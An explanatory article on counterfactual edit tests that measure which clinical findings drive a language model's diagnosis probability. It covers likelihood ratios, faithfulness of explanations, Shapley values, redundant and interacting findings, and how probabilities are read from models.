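# Testing which findings drive a language model's diagnosis by editing the case

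## What an edit test is and what it is meant to show

A counterfactual edit test is a way to find out which parts of a patient's case affect a large language model's diagnosis. The tester changes one finding, leaves the rest of the text alone, and compares the model's answers before and after. A finding here is a single symptom, a sign that a doctor sees on examination, a test result or an item of the patient's history.

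Suppose the case reads like this:

> A 58-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with sudden, severe shortness of breath. She had a knee replacement three weeks ago. Her left calf is painful and swollen, and it hurts more when the doctor presses on it. Her heart rate is 104 beats per minute. This morning she coughed up a little blood.

The obvious worry is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs, often from a vein in the leg. The patient is invented, but her findings are ordinary for this disease. van Es, Takada and colleagues (2023) pooled the records of 28,305 patients with suspected embolism in *Diagnostic management of acute pulmonary embolism*. Their formula for predicting an embolism includes recent surgery, signs of a clot in the leg and coughing up blood. Only about 16% of the patients had a clot, because none of these findings is specific to the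 disease.

The tester gives the model the case and asks how likely pulmonary embolism is. The answer might be 70%. The tester then rewrites the calf sentence as "Her left calf is neither painful nor swollen", changes nothing else, and asks the same question in a fresh session, so that the first answer cannot affect the second. The answer might now be 45%. The probability shift is the first number minus the second, here 25 percentage points. A negative shift would mean that the edit had raised the model's probability for the diagnosis. The tester then treats the size of the shift as a measure of the finding's importance, and most of the difficulty lies in this last step.

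When a language model does the editing, it needs explicit rules to keep the rest of the case the same. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instructs its editing model to copy the whole case word for word first and only then alter the listed phrases. The edited version must stay within 5% of the original length, and the model may not replace details with a summary such as "unremarkable". One edit may cover a group of related findings, as the calf edit above does with pain, swelling and tenderness.

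Comparing one answer from before the edit with one from after it is not enough, because a model's answer can change even when the case has not. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, described 384 artificial patients with suspected pulmonary embolism to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, asked whether the probability of embolism was low, intermediate or high, and then ran the identical prompts again. Between the two runs, 27% of the patients changed category under one prompt wording and 23% under another.

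### Six ways to change a finding

You and colleagues use six edit operations. Applied to the woman with the swollen calf, they look like this:

| Operation | Original text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Negate | "Her left calf is painful and swollen" | "Her left calf is neither painful nor swollen" |
| Remove | "This morning she coughed up a little blood" | (sentence deleted) |
| Replace | "a knee replacement three weeks ago" | "a cataract operation three weeks ago" |
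| Weaken | "sudden, severe shortness of breath" | "sudden, mild shortness of breath" |
| Intensify | "104 beats per minute" | "138 beats per minute" |
| Insert | (nothing) | "She had a clot in a leg vein two years ago" |

A replacement can change very little of the case's text. In one pair from *MedEinst* (2026), a benchmark of paired cases, the patient's history changes from spontaneous pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) to deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein), while the long description of symptoms stays identical.

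Negating a finding makes it known to be absent, while removing it makes it unknown. With the calf sentence removed, the text fits a woman whose calf nobody has examined. The difference matters just as much when the original finding is negative. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, point out that deleting "no chest pain" from a case does not assert that the patient has chest pain.

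Negating a finding also adds an explicit negative to the case, which may have its own effect on the model's answer. Heston and Hwang presented the same clinical information in two wordings. The first listed every absent finding separately, while the second listed only the findings that were present, with a line to the effect that everything else was absent. Of the 217 patients whom a standard clinical score rates as high risk, the model rated 24.2% as low risk under the first wording and 1.4% under the second. Heston and Hwang suspect that the separately listed negatives caused the difference, though the prompts also differed in length and layout.

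### Where the probability comes from

There are three ways to get a diagnosis probability from a model. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words or answer letter that name the diagnosis. Liao and colleagues measured it for every option in a multiple-choice list. Stated probability is the percentage the model writes when asked how likely the diagnosis is. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) compared a model's stated probabilities with the estimates of 553 clinicians. Sampled frequency is the share of repeated runs in which the model gives the diagnosis.

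You and colleagues use token probabilities where they can get them and stated probabilities where they cannot. From the values before and after the edit, they calculate a score called the Counterfactual Probability Gap. It is unclear whether any of these numbers matches what a doctor means by a probability. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that next-word probability is not pre-test probability.

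### Odds and likelihood ratios

Pre-test probability is how likely a disease is before new information, and post-test probability is how likely it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio links the two. It is how many times as common a finding is in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If 60% of patients with a disease have a finding and 15% of patients without the disease do, the likelihood ratio is 4.

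A likelihood ratio multiplies odds, not probabilities, so the calculation needs a conversion at each end:

- odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)
- post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio
- probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

If the pre-test probability is 20%, the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is a probability of 50%.

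The correct shift in probability depends on whether an edit removes a finding or negates it, because the absence of a finding has its own likelihood ratio, usually below 1. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, works through the PSA blood test for prostate cancer in an 80-year-old man, assuming a pre-test probability of 80%. A positive result (likelihood ratio 10.3) raises the probability to 98%, and a negative result (likelihood ratio 0.3) lowers it to 55%. If a written case includes the positive result, deleting it should move a perfect reasoner's estimate from 98% back to 80%, a shift of 18 points. Changing it to a negative result should move the estimate to 55%, a shift of 43 points.

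How much a finding changes the probability of a diagnosis also depends on the starting probability. *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (de Alencar, Helseth and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that a patient with chest pain has a blocked coronary artery. It gives a raised ST segment on the heart tracing (ECG) a likelihood ratio of 12.5. This finding raises the probability from 0.8% to 9.2% in a 17-year-old boy and from 19.6% to 75% in a 58-year-old man. The evidence is equally strong in both patients, but the probability rises by about 8 percentage points in the boy and 55 in the man.

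De Alencar and colleagues also do something very like an edit test by hand. They start with a woman in her early forties, whose probability is 1.4%. Typical heart pain that spreads to both arms raises it to 6.6%, and an ECG with signs specific to a blocked artery raises it to about 50%. In what they call a counter-factual exercise, they change the pain to sharp pain that worsens with breathing and remove those signs from the ECG, and her probability falls below 0.2%. Their threshold for sending a patient to have the arteries imaged is 10%, so the edits reverse the decision to send her immediately.

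They changed two findings together, however, so the exercise cannot show which one did the work. The same arithmetic gives about 1.6% if only the ECG changes and about 9% if only the pain does. Either edit alone would have taken her below the threshold. (All of this multiplies likelihood ratios one after another, which treats the findings as separate clues. A painful calf and a swollen calf are not really separate clues.)

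### Three claims that one shift can support

Someone might cite the 25-point shift from the calf edit as evidence that the calf finding influenced the model, that the model's explanation of its diagnosis is faithful, or that the calf finding matters clinically. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

The test comes closest to measuring influence. Even for that, the tester needs control edits, which are edits of similar size that should not affect the diagnosis. These show how much any change to the text affects the model's answer. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues for such controls, having found that across 919 exam-style vignettes, harmless changes to the text flipped answers about as often as swapping the patient's gender did.

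An explanation is faithful only if the findings it cites actually influenced the model's answer. Suppose the model writes, alongside its 70% estimate, "A swollen calf soon after surgery suggests a clot." This explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces people and resembles what a doctor would say. If negating the calf finding left the probability at 70%, while changing the heart rate to 72 cut it to 40%, the explanation would be just as plausible, but there would be reason to doubt that it was faithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. For example, a model might write that it settled on embolism because the patient is a woman. No doctor would accept that as a reason, but it might accurately describe what drove the output.

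Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson, while a doctor would notice flawed reasoning or an invented detail. They doubt that models' explanations of their own answers are faithful in general, partly because a model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warned that the demand for user-friendly explanations may be making them more plausible but less faithful.

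An edit test can bear on faithfulness only when there is an explanation to compare with the result. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, caution that a changed output after an edit does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful. The explanation may correctly cite the calf finding but omit something that affected the answer more. They prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, following a definition by Jacovi and Goldberg that much of this literature uses. Under that definition, faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the output.

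Clinical importance has to be judged independently of the model, because a model can respond strongly to a finding that should not count. Liao and colleagues had five medical reviewers judge 130 combinations of findings that strongly affected models' preferences between diagnoses. The reviewers accepted 111, found 8 questionable and rejected 11. In some of the rejected combinations, "no recent travel" increased support for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, or for allergic sinusitis, which makes no clinical sense.

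The revised Geneva score, the point system that Heston and Hwang used, is one available standard for the invented patient. She gets 2 points for surgery within the past month, 2 for coughing up blood, 5 for a heart rate of 95 or more, 3 for pain in one leg, and 4 for swelling with tenderness over the deep veins. Her total is 16, and 11 or more is high risk. Negating the calf findings removes 7 points and leaves her at 9, which is intermediate risk. By this score, a model's probability should fall after that edit.

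Standards can differ on how much a finding matters. A fast heart rate gets more points than any other item in the Geneva score. Van Es and colleagues considered a heart rate above 100 for their formula but left it out of the final version. Their formula includes D-dimer, a blood test for clotting, and how much a finding adds depends on what else the doctor already knows.

### Who wants such tests

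Doctors already ask each other "what if" questions about their cases. *5 Tips for Residents New to Teaching Medical Students*, a 2017 teaching guide, recommends asking a student what would change if the patient had another symptom, or if the history or examination were different. One patient can then serve as several cases. *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students' clinical reasoning*, a 2025 review, lists a similar question that teachers use to probe how a newly discovered finding changes a student's thinking. In *Ensuring Knowledge Transfer* (2026), students who worked with simulated patients reported that "what-if" discussions made them think about the reasons for their decisions as well as the steps. You and colleagues based their method on this habit, which they describe as a guard against anchoring, the tendency to stick with a first impression after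 the evidence has changed.

An edit test gives less information than a teacher gets by asking a student, "What if she had no fever?" The student explains what would change and why, and the teacher can argue with the reasoning. An edit test produces a second answer from the model without explaining why it differs from the first.

Clinicians who use prediction software want to know what a particular output depends on. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a 2025 review, found 11 studies in which health professionals cared about which features a system had included and how important each was. According to *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), one of the standard forms of explanation is a statement of how the output would change if a feature changed. An edit test produces explanations of this kind without access to the model's internals.

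Developers can use the result inside a diagnostic system. In the system by You et al., several copies of a model, each in the role of a different specialist, edit the case to see which findings their preferred diagnosis depends on before they debate it.

Auditors worry that a correct diagnosis can rest on weak or irrelevant evidence, which a count of correct answers will not reveal. Liao and colleagues describe their audit as a behavioural test of whether a model's preference changes sensibly when evidence is added or removed, and they do not claim that it recovers hidden reasoning. When they compared five models on the same cases, ranking the models by accuracy gave a different order from ranking them by how strongly they relied on evidence that supports the correct diagnosis.

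## What a single edit can establish in theory

An edit test is an experiment on the model. If nothing else changed between the two runs, the edit caused the shift in probability.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) specifies what "nothing else" covers. It divides a written question into separate pieces of information, which in a medical case are the findings, and everything else in the text, such as style and sentence structure. The shift measures the effect of one finding only if the other findings and the rest of the text stay the same.

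The instructions, the list of candidate diagnoses and the version of the model also have to stay the same. The model's randomness is harder to control, so Matton and colleagues average over it by collecting 50 answers to each version of a question.

In a real patient, findings can affect one another. The woman with the swollen calf had a knee replacement three weeks ago, and her calf might never have swollen without it. Changing the knee replacement to a cataract operation in the case text leaves the calf swollen. The edit therefore measures what statisticians call a direct effect, which excludes any effect that runs through the other findings.

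*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) starts with a causal model of how the facts in a text produce one another. The method changes one fact, lets the change spread to whatever depends on it, and then has a language model write the new text. The random influences, the text template and the imagined author stay the same. One of the paper's three datasets is about detecting disease. A test of this kind shows how the tested model's answer would differ if the patient had never had an operation, but not how much the sentence about the operation matters, because several other sentences may have changed with it.

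The simpler edit can describe patients who hardly ever exist. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this is acceptable when the question is about the algorithm. They distinguish a person's true features from the inputs given to the program, and note that only the inputs cause the output.

Their example works for two findings that always occur together. Suppose half of all patients have both findings and half have neither, and a program outputs 1 if the first finding is present and 0 if it is absent, without using the second. Patients with the second finding still get an average output of 1, compared with 0.5 for all patients, because they also have the first finding. An importance score based on such comparisons gives each finding 0.25. Changing the inputs one at a time correctly shows that the second finding has no effect.

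### Counterfactuals about the patient

The question "What if her calf were not swollen?" can be about the text of the case or about the woman herself. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, built a diagnostic program around questions about the patient, such as which symptoms would remain if a doctor cured a particular disease.

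"Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning" gives the example of an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among elderly smokers, so this patient may well have it. But it probably isn't causing these symptoms, and a good doctor would suggest something like angina instead. A program that ranks diseases only by how probable they are can miss the difference between a disease the patient has and one that is causing the symptoms.

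Richens and colleagues propose two measures:

- The expected disablement of a disease is the number of the patient's symptoms that should disappear if a doctor cured that disease alone.
- The expected sufficiency of a disease is the number of the patient's symptoms that should persist if every other possible cause went away.

Their program assumes that each disease a patient has can trigger a symptom, that each trigger sometimes fails independently of the others, and that one successful trigger is enough to cause the symptom. As an invented example of how the two measures can differ, suppose 100 patients all have both a pulmonary embolism and heart failure. The embolism triggers breathlessness in 80% of them, and the heart failure triggers it in 25%. Then 60 patients are breathless from the embolism alone, 5 from the heart failure alone and 20 from both, while 15 are not breathless.

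Among the 85 breathless patients, curing the embolism would relieve 60, so its expected disablement per patient is 60 ÷ 85, or about 0.71 of a symptom. Removing the heart failure would leave 80 breathless, so the embolism's expected sufficiency is 80 ÷ 85, or about 0.94. The two scores differ because 20 patients have two working triggers.

Richens and colleagues tested two ways of ranking diseases, both using the same disease model, on 1,671 written cases and compared them with 44 doctors. The doctors averaged 71.40% accuracy, while ranking by probability gave 72.52% and ranking by expected sufficiency gave 77.26%. Most of the gain from using expected sufficiency instead of probability came further down the list of candidate diseases, and the gain for the top-ranked disease alone was only 2.5%.

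An edit test cannot show which symptoms would go away if a disease were cured. It tests how the sentence about a swollen calf affects the language model's diagnosis, while the effect of a cure depends on how the disease causes the swelling in the patient. Deleting the word "smoker" might rightly lower a model's probability for emphysema, but the patient's nausea would still need another explanation. To answer questions about cures, Richens and colleagues needed a map of which diseases cause which symptoms, with a probability for every link, and a pair of edited texts doesn't provide one.

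### Necessary and sufficient findings

Saying that a finding mattered to the model's answer can have more than one meaning. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) distinguish necessity from sufficiency in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*. A finding is necessary for an answer if changing that finding, and nothing else, changes the answer. It is sufficient if its presence guarantees the answer whatever the other findings are.

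They illustrate this with a rule that adds up points and outputs yes when the total is 0.5 or more. The first feature is worth 0.4 and the second and third are worth 0.1 each, so a case with all three scores 0.6.

- Without the first feature the score is 0.2 and the answer becomes no, so the first feature is necessary.
- Without the second feature the score is 0.5 and the answer is still yes. The same goes for the third.
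- Without the second and the third the score is 0.4 and the answer becomes no.
- No feature is sufficient, because even the first scores only 0.4 by itself.

The second and third features contribute to the answer, but removing one feature at a time would show no effect for either. Both count as causes under a looser notion from philosophy, actual causation. A feature is an actual cause if changing it would change the answer for some setting of the other features.

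A diagnosis's probability changes by degrees, so a finding can be more or less necessary or sufficient for it. Deleting a finding from the full case measures how necessary it is in that case. To measure how sufficient it is, the tester has to add it to a bare case and see how far the probability rises. The two results can be very different.

### Redundant findings

In a hypothetical example, a case describes a man with mild breathlessness and contains two further sentences. Finding A is a CT report of a clot in a lung artery. Finding B is a line in the ward notes stating that a scan confirmed an embolism. The model gives embolism a probability of 0.95 if at least one of these sentences is present and 0.10 if neither is.

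Deleting either sentence A or sentence B alone leaves the probability at 0.95, because the other sentence is still there. Deleting both drops it to 0.10, a shift of 0.85. A tester who tried only the single deletions would wrongly report that the model ignores the scan.

Researchers who study causation have long known this problem as overdetermination. In a related problem, preemption, one cause blocks another that would have had the same result. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who has bad credit. A lender refuses her a loan because she is a woman and never checks her credit. Changing only her gender or only her credit would not get her the loan. A record of whether the lender checked her credit would show which cause was at work. Someone who only edits text and reads the answers has no such record, so they cannot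 tell a model that uses both scan sentences from one that uses the first it finds.

One way to give redundant causes some credit is to count how many other things would have to change before each cause became decisive. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) applies this to a candidate who wins a vote by 11 to 0. Five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or 1/6. Each of the two scan sentences becomes decisive once the other is removed, so each gets 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 1/2.

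*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tested three leading language models on linguistic puzzles with a single example deleted from each. Accuracy changed only modestly, largely because many of the deleted examples were redundant.

Deleting a finding may not change a model's answer, even if the model relies on that finding, because the model may infer it from the rest of the case. Matton and colleagues suspect this happened with a medical exam question about a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice. She "is noted to be anorexic", insists she is fat and refuses hospital meals. All three models they tested cited the eating disorder in every explanation, yet deleting the statement that she is anorexic hardly changed their answers. If the models inferred the eating disorder from the other details, this result doesn't show that their explanations were unfaithful. Matton and colleagues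 suggest editing related findings together in future tests. They also expect replacing a finding to cause less of this problem than removing it, since the model can use the new value instead of guessing the missing one.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a standard way to divide credit among things that work together. It comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players. For findings in a case, it works like this:

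1. Start with a version of the case that contains none of the findings under test.
2. Put the findings in some order and add them one at a time.
3. Record how much the probability rises or falls as each finding goes in.
4. Repeat for every possible order, and average the results for each finding.

Two findings can be added in two orders. If A is added first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.95, and B then adds nothing. If B is added first, it raises the probability by the same 0.85, and A then adds nothing. Each finding's average contribution is therefore (0.85 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.425. The two values add up to 0.85, the difference in probability between the case with both findings and the case with neither. Shapley values always add up in this way, unlike the shifts from single deletions.

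The usual formula gives the same average without listing the orders. It weights the change in probability from adding the finding to each set of other findings, then sums the weighted changes over all sets. With n findings in total and s in the set, the weight is s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!, the share of orders in which exactly that set comes before the added finding. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) uses this formula to measure how individual adjectives in a prompt affect a model's accuracy.

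The main obstacle to testing every combination of findings is the number of versions required. Each finding can be included or left out, so n findings make 2ⁿ versions of the case. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five parts of a prompt, but eight findings make 256 versions, and twenty make more than a million. Deleting eight findings one at a time requires only nine versions, including the original.

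These counts assume that one call to the model yields a probability. If the tester instead estimates the probability by running each version 50 times, eight findings take 12,800 calls per patient. Averaging over a random sample of orders takes fewer calls. With twenty findings, 200 random orders take about 3,800 versions of the case.

A large Shapley value does not mean that deleting the finding would change the answer. Mothilal and colleagues tested this on ordinary prediction programs, using SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple formula to the program's behaviour near one case. In a dataset of German credit applications, attempts to change the prediction by altering only one of the three top-ranked features had a success rate that was often below 30%, whereas altering the features outside the top three could nearly always change it.

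They also studied a program that uses more than 200 features to predict whether a patient will be admitted to hospital. SHAP ranked demographic features highest, while LIME ranked the patient's main complaint highest. A third method, which looks for small changes that reverse the prediction, gave more weight to the triage features. Analysts who each used only one of these methods would confidently reach quite different conclusions about the program.

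### Findings that matter only together

Fever and a recent trip to a region where malaria is common together suggest malaria, but either alone hardly does. Suppose a model's probability for malaria is 0.95 if the case mentions both findings and 0.10 otherwise. Deleting either finding lowers the probability by 0.85, and so does deleting both. The two single-deletion shifts therefore add up to 1.70, twice the effect of deleting both.

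The Shapley values are 0.425 each, the same as for the redundant scan sentences. The table compares the two pairs with a third, in which each finding adds half of the total.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with A and B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| With A only | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.525 |
| With B only | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.525 |
| With neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
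| Shift from deleting A alone | 0 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| Shift from deleting both | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Interaction | −0.85 | +0.85 | 0 |

The last row distinguishes the three. It takes the probability with both findings, subtracts the probability with A only and the probability with B only, and adds the probability with neither. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which applies the same calculation to robot-control models, interprets a positive result as a sign that two inputs complement each other. A negative result suggests that they are redundant or that one suppresses the other.

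In medicine, a negative interaction can be reasonable. Liao and colleagues point out that two overlapping signs of asthma may be redundant, while evidence for pneumonia may lower a model's preference for asthma because it supports a competing diagnosis. The arithmetic can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to look at what the findings mean.

Testing larger groups quickly requires many more model calls. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX* that most methods for measuring interactions can handle at most about 20 inputs. Their method handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations matter and choosing which inputs to hide to find them. By their formula, that still takes roughly 38,000 calls for one text. They illustrate the need for such methods with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A method that scores words separately credits "never" and "fails"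 with positive sentiment, although the positive sentiment comes from their combination.

### Probability or odds

So far every shift has been a difference between two probabilities. Suppose one edit lowers a model's probability from 0.98 to 0.90 and another, in a different case, lowers it from 0.50 to 0.42. Both shifts are 0.08. But the first edit lowers the odds from 49 to 9, a factor of about 5.4, while the second lowers them from 1 to about 0.72, a factor of only about 1.4.

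The ranking of two edits can reverse when the tester compares odds instead of subtracting probabilities. A fall from 0.50 to 0.40 is larger than a fall from 0.98 to 0.90 by subtraction, but it divides the odds by 1.5, while the second fall divides them by about 5.4.

For a single diagnosis in a single case, the choice of scale does not affect the ranking of edits. All the edits start from the same probability, so the one that ends lowest has the largest fall on either scale. The choice starts to matter when someone compares findings across patients or averages the shifts over a dataset.

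The scale also affects which findings look redundant. Take two independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 10:

| Starting probability | With one finding | With both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% | +0.33 |
| 50% | 91% | 99% | −0.33 |

The findings carry the same weight in both rows, and neither affects the weight of the other. Yet when measured in probabilities, they seem to depend on each other in the first patient and to duplicate each other in the second. The second result arises only because a probability cannot go above 100%. On the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), where independent pieces of evidence add up, both interactions are zero. The two scan sentences, by contrast, have a strongly negative interaction on either scale.

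Log-odds suit questions about how much weight a model gives to a finding, and they can be compared directly with likelihood ratios. Probabilities are more useful for asking what a doctor would do. Under the 10% threshold for imaging that de Alencar and colleagues use, a fall from 12% to 8% would change the decision to order imaging, but a fall from 98% to 90% would not.

When a probability is close to 0 or 1, a small change in it can change the odds a lot. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 divides the odds by about 10, though few doctors would care about the difference. If a model gives the same diagnosis in all 50 runs, the estimated odds are infinite. Matton and colleagues, who work with log-odds, keep their estimates finite with a statistical model that pools information across questions.

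Liao and colleagues use a related scale, the difference in log-probability between a diagnosis and its closest competitor. Some of their cases mention a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Removing this history lowered the score for that diagnosis by 9.50 in Qwen2.5-7B, but myasthenia gravis still ranked first. In BioMistral-7B, the score fell by only 6.13, but a different diagnosis then ranked first. A tester should report both the size of the shift and whether the top diagnosis changed, since one doesn't determine the other.

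### Which claims need group edits

If editing one finding shifts the model's probability clearly more than control edits do, that finding influenced the probability in that case, with the other findings as written. The same finding may have no effect in another patient's case if that case contains a substitute for it, or lacks another finding that it must be combined with to have an effect.

A shift of zero supports a weaker claim, namely that the model did not need the finding there. It does not show that the model ignored it. Other claims need more versions of the case:

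| Claim about the model | Versions of the case to compare |
|---|---|
| The finding influenced this answer | Original, edited version and control edits |
| The model does not use the finding | The same, repeated with every plausible substitute removed |
| The finding is enough by itself | A bare case with and without the finding |
| Two findings are redundant, or need each other | Both, each alone, and neither |
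| The finding deserves a certain share of the credit | All combinations, or a random sample of orders |

Liao and colleagues measured how much testing one finding at a time misses. With eight findings per case, one-finding tests used 9 versions of the case and captured 18.0% of the strength of the main effects that a search up to groups of three had found. Adding pairs took 37 versions and captured 45.6%. The one-finding tests found none of the 11 combinations that medical reviewers had rejected as invalid, and adding pairs found 4. The search up to groups of three took 93 versions and found all 11, but only because the reviewers' sample came from that search, so nobody knows what larger groups would have added.

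Medical knowledge can narrow the search by suggesting which findings to delete together. For the woman with the swollen calf, the calf findings are a natural group. If deleting the whole group lowers the probability, the tester can put the findings back one at a time to see which is enough to restore it. If deleting the group changes nothing, the model may not be using these findings, or it may be getting the same information from the recent surgery. A group that mixes evidence for and against the diagnosis is a poor choice because the two effects can cancel out.

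## Whether the number read from the model is a diagnosis probability

The model's 70% for pulmonary embolism may not be the probability that the patient has it, although the arithmetic so far has assumed that it is. A token probability, a stated probability and a sampled frequency can differ widely for the same case, and none of them has to match how common the disease is among similar patients. If the 70% is not a diagnosis probability, then the shift after editing a finding is not a change in diagnosis probability either.

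### Scoring the name of a diagnosis

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. To score a diagnosis with several tokens, the tester multiplies the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, and so on. If the model assigns "pulmonary" a probability of 0.30 and then assigns "embolism" 0.80, the full name gets 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. In practice, programs add the logarithms of these probabilities, which gives the logarithm of the same product.

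The rest of the probability goes to other diagnoses and to text that isn't a diagnosis. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore divide each candidate diagnosis's probability by the total for all ten candidates in the case. In their example, one candidate has 0.24 and all ten together have 0.60, so the normalised probability is 0.24 ÷ 0.60 = 0.40. This step can hide an edit's effect, because the result would still be 0.40 if the edit halved both numbers.

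Every extra token multiplies a name's score by a number below 1, which puts long names at a disadvantage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3.1 8B chose short topic labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. The usual remedy is to average over the tokens: if a name has n tokens, take the nth root of its score. But averaging favours names whose later tokens are easy to guess. For example, after "Business &", the model is almost certain to write "Finance", which raises the average.

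Averaging also shrinks the shift in an edit test. Suppose the two candidates are an embolism name with four tokens and a pneumonia name with two. Their scores are 0.24 and 0.06 before the edit, and both are 0.06 afterwards.

| | Full score | Averaged over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Embolism before the edit | 80% | 74% |
| Embolism after the edit | 50% | 67% |
| Shift | 30 points | 7 points |

The model behaved the same way in both columns. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add a second correction, dividing each diagnosis name's averaged score by the score that name gets when the input is empty or meaningless. This correction doesn't affect the change in the odds between two diagnoses, because it changes each name's score by the same factor before and after the edit.

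The scoring method also matters in real data. Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, had small models sort sentences from medical abstracts into five types and checked their calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. With full scores, a biomedical model called BioMistral was better calibrated than a general one. With averaged scores the order reversed, although neither model's accuracy changed by more than 1.4 percentage points. Rasmussen and Qin point out that only the full score gives the model's actual distribution over the listed names; averaging is a rule of thumb.

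*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) describes a third method, a probability tree. At each step, it normalises the probabilities over the tokens that could continue a name on the list. If only one token could, its probability becomes 1, so a predictable ending doesn't change the name's score.

A model's probability for pulmonary embolism might be split among several wordings, such as "PE", "pulmonary embolus" and "a clot in the lung". A tester who scores only "pulmonary embolism" misses the probability on the others. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem with words such as "computer" and "PC". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) showed that the problem cannot change the top answer if the probability lost to other wordings is smaller than the gap between the two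 leading options.

That is less reassuring for an edit test, which uses the number itself. If an edit happens to add an abbreviation to the case, the model may become more likely to abbreviate. Probability could then move from "pulmonary embolism" to "PE", and the tester would record a shift even though the diagnosis was the same.

Even formatting can affect the probability read from the model. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues asked open models available in late 2025 to complete a sentence with a diagnosis. Mistral Small put an average of 25% of its probability on tokens outside the expected list because of its tendency to put the diagnosis in bold type. Gemma 3 27B put almost none outside the list.

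### Scoring answer letters

If the tester labels the diagnoses A, B, C and so on, and scores only the letters, name length and synonyms no longer affect the score, but position in the list does. Mondal and colleagues found that models favoured some options, such as the first, even when the text said that all were equally likely. The tester therefore has to keep the list in the same order before and after the edit.

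A closed list also forces the probabilities to add up to 100%, even if the right diagnosis isn't on it. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) included 18 such cases in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*. Six of the nine model set-ups they tested still gave at least one wrong answer a probability of 90% or more. When they added "None of the above" to the list, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol never chose it.

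Negating the finding that pointed to a listed disease may leave an unlisted disease as the best explanation. The probability that the listed disease loses then has to go to another diagnosis on the list. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) allows for this by adding an "OTHER" entry, to which the model must also assign a probability.

### Asking for a percentage

A stated probability needs no access to the model's internals, and the model can give it after any amount of reasoning, but models tend to give round numbers. *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models* (Gu, Desai and colleagues, 2024) found that the stated values usually came in steps of ten. Such rounding hides a change from 74% to 66% and makes a change from 76% to 74% look like 10 points. In some answers, the model chose one of two options but gave it a probability below 50%.

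### Counting repeated answers

A sampled frequency has an advantage over scoring a single name, because the tester can group synonyms after the runs. However, it has sampling error. If the true frequency is p and there are n runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). With 50 runs, the standard error is largest when p is 0.5, at about 0.07.

A shift is the difference between two such estimates, so with 50 runs of each version, its standard error is about 10 percentage points when both estimates are near 50%. A 10-point shift is therefore no larger than its standard error, and halving that error takes 200 runs of each version. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If all 50 runs give embolism, the estimated error is zero, but the model might still give another answer up to about 6% of the time.

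The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If the answer is a single letter with no reasoning before it, then at temperature 1 the model draws letters with exactly their token probabilities, so counting repeated answers is a slower way to estimate those probabilities than reading them directly. At temperature 0.5, a split of 70% to 30% becomes about 84% to 16%. At zero, the model should always give the leading answer, so an edit has no visible effect unless it changes which answer leads.

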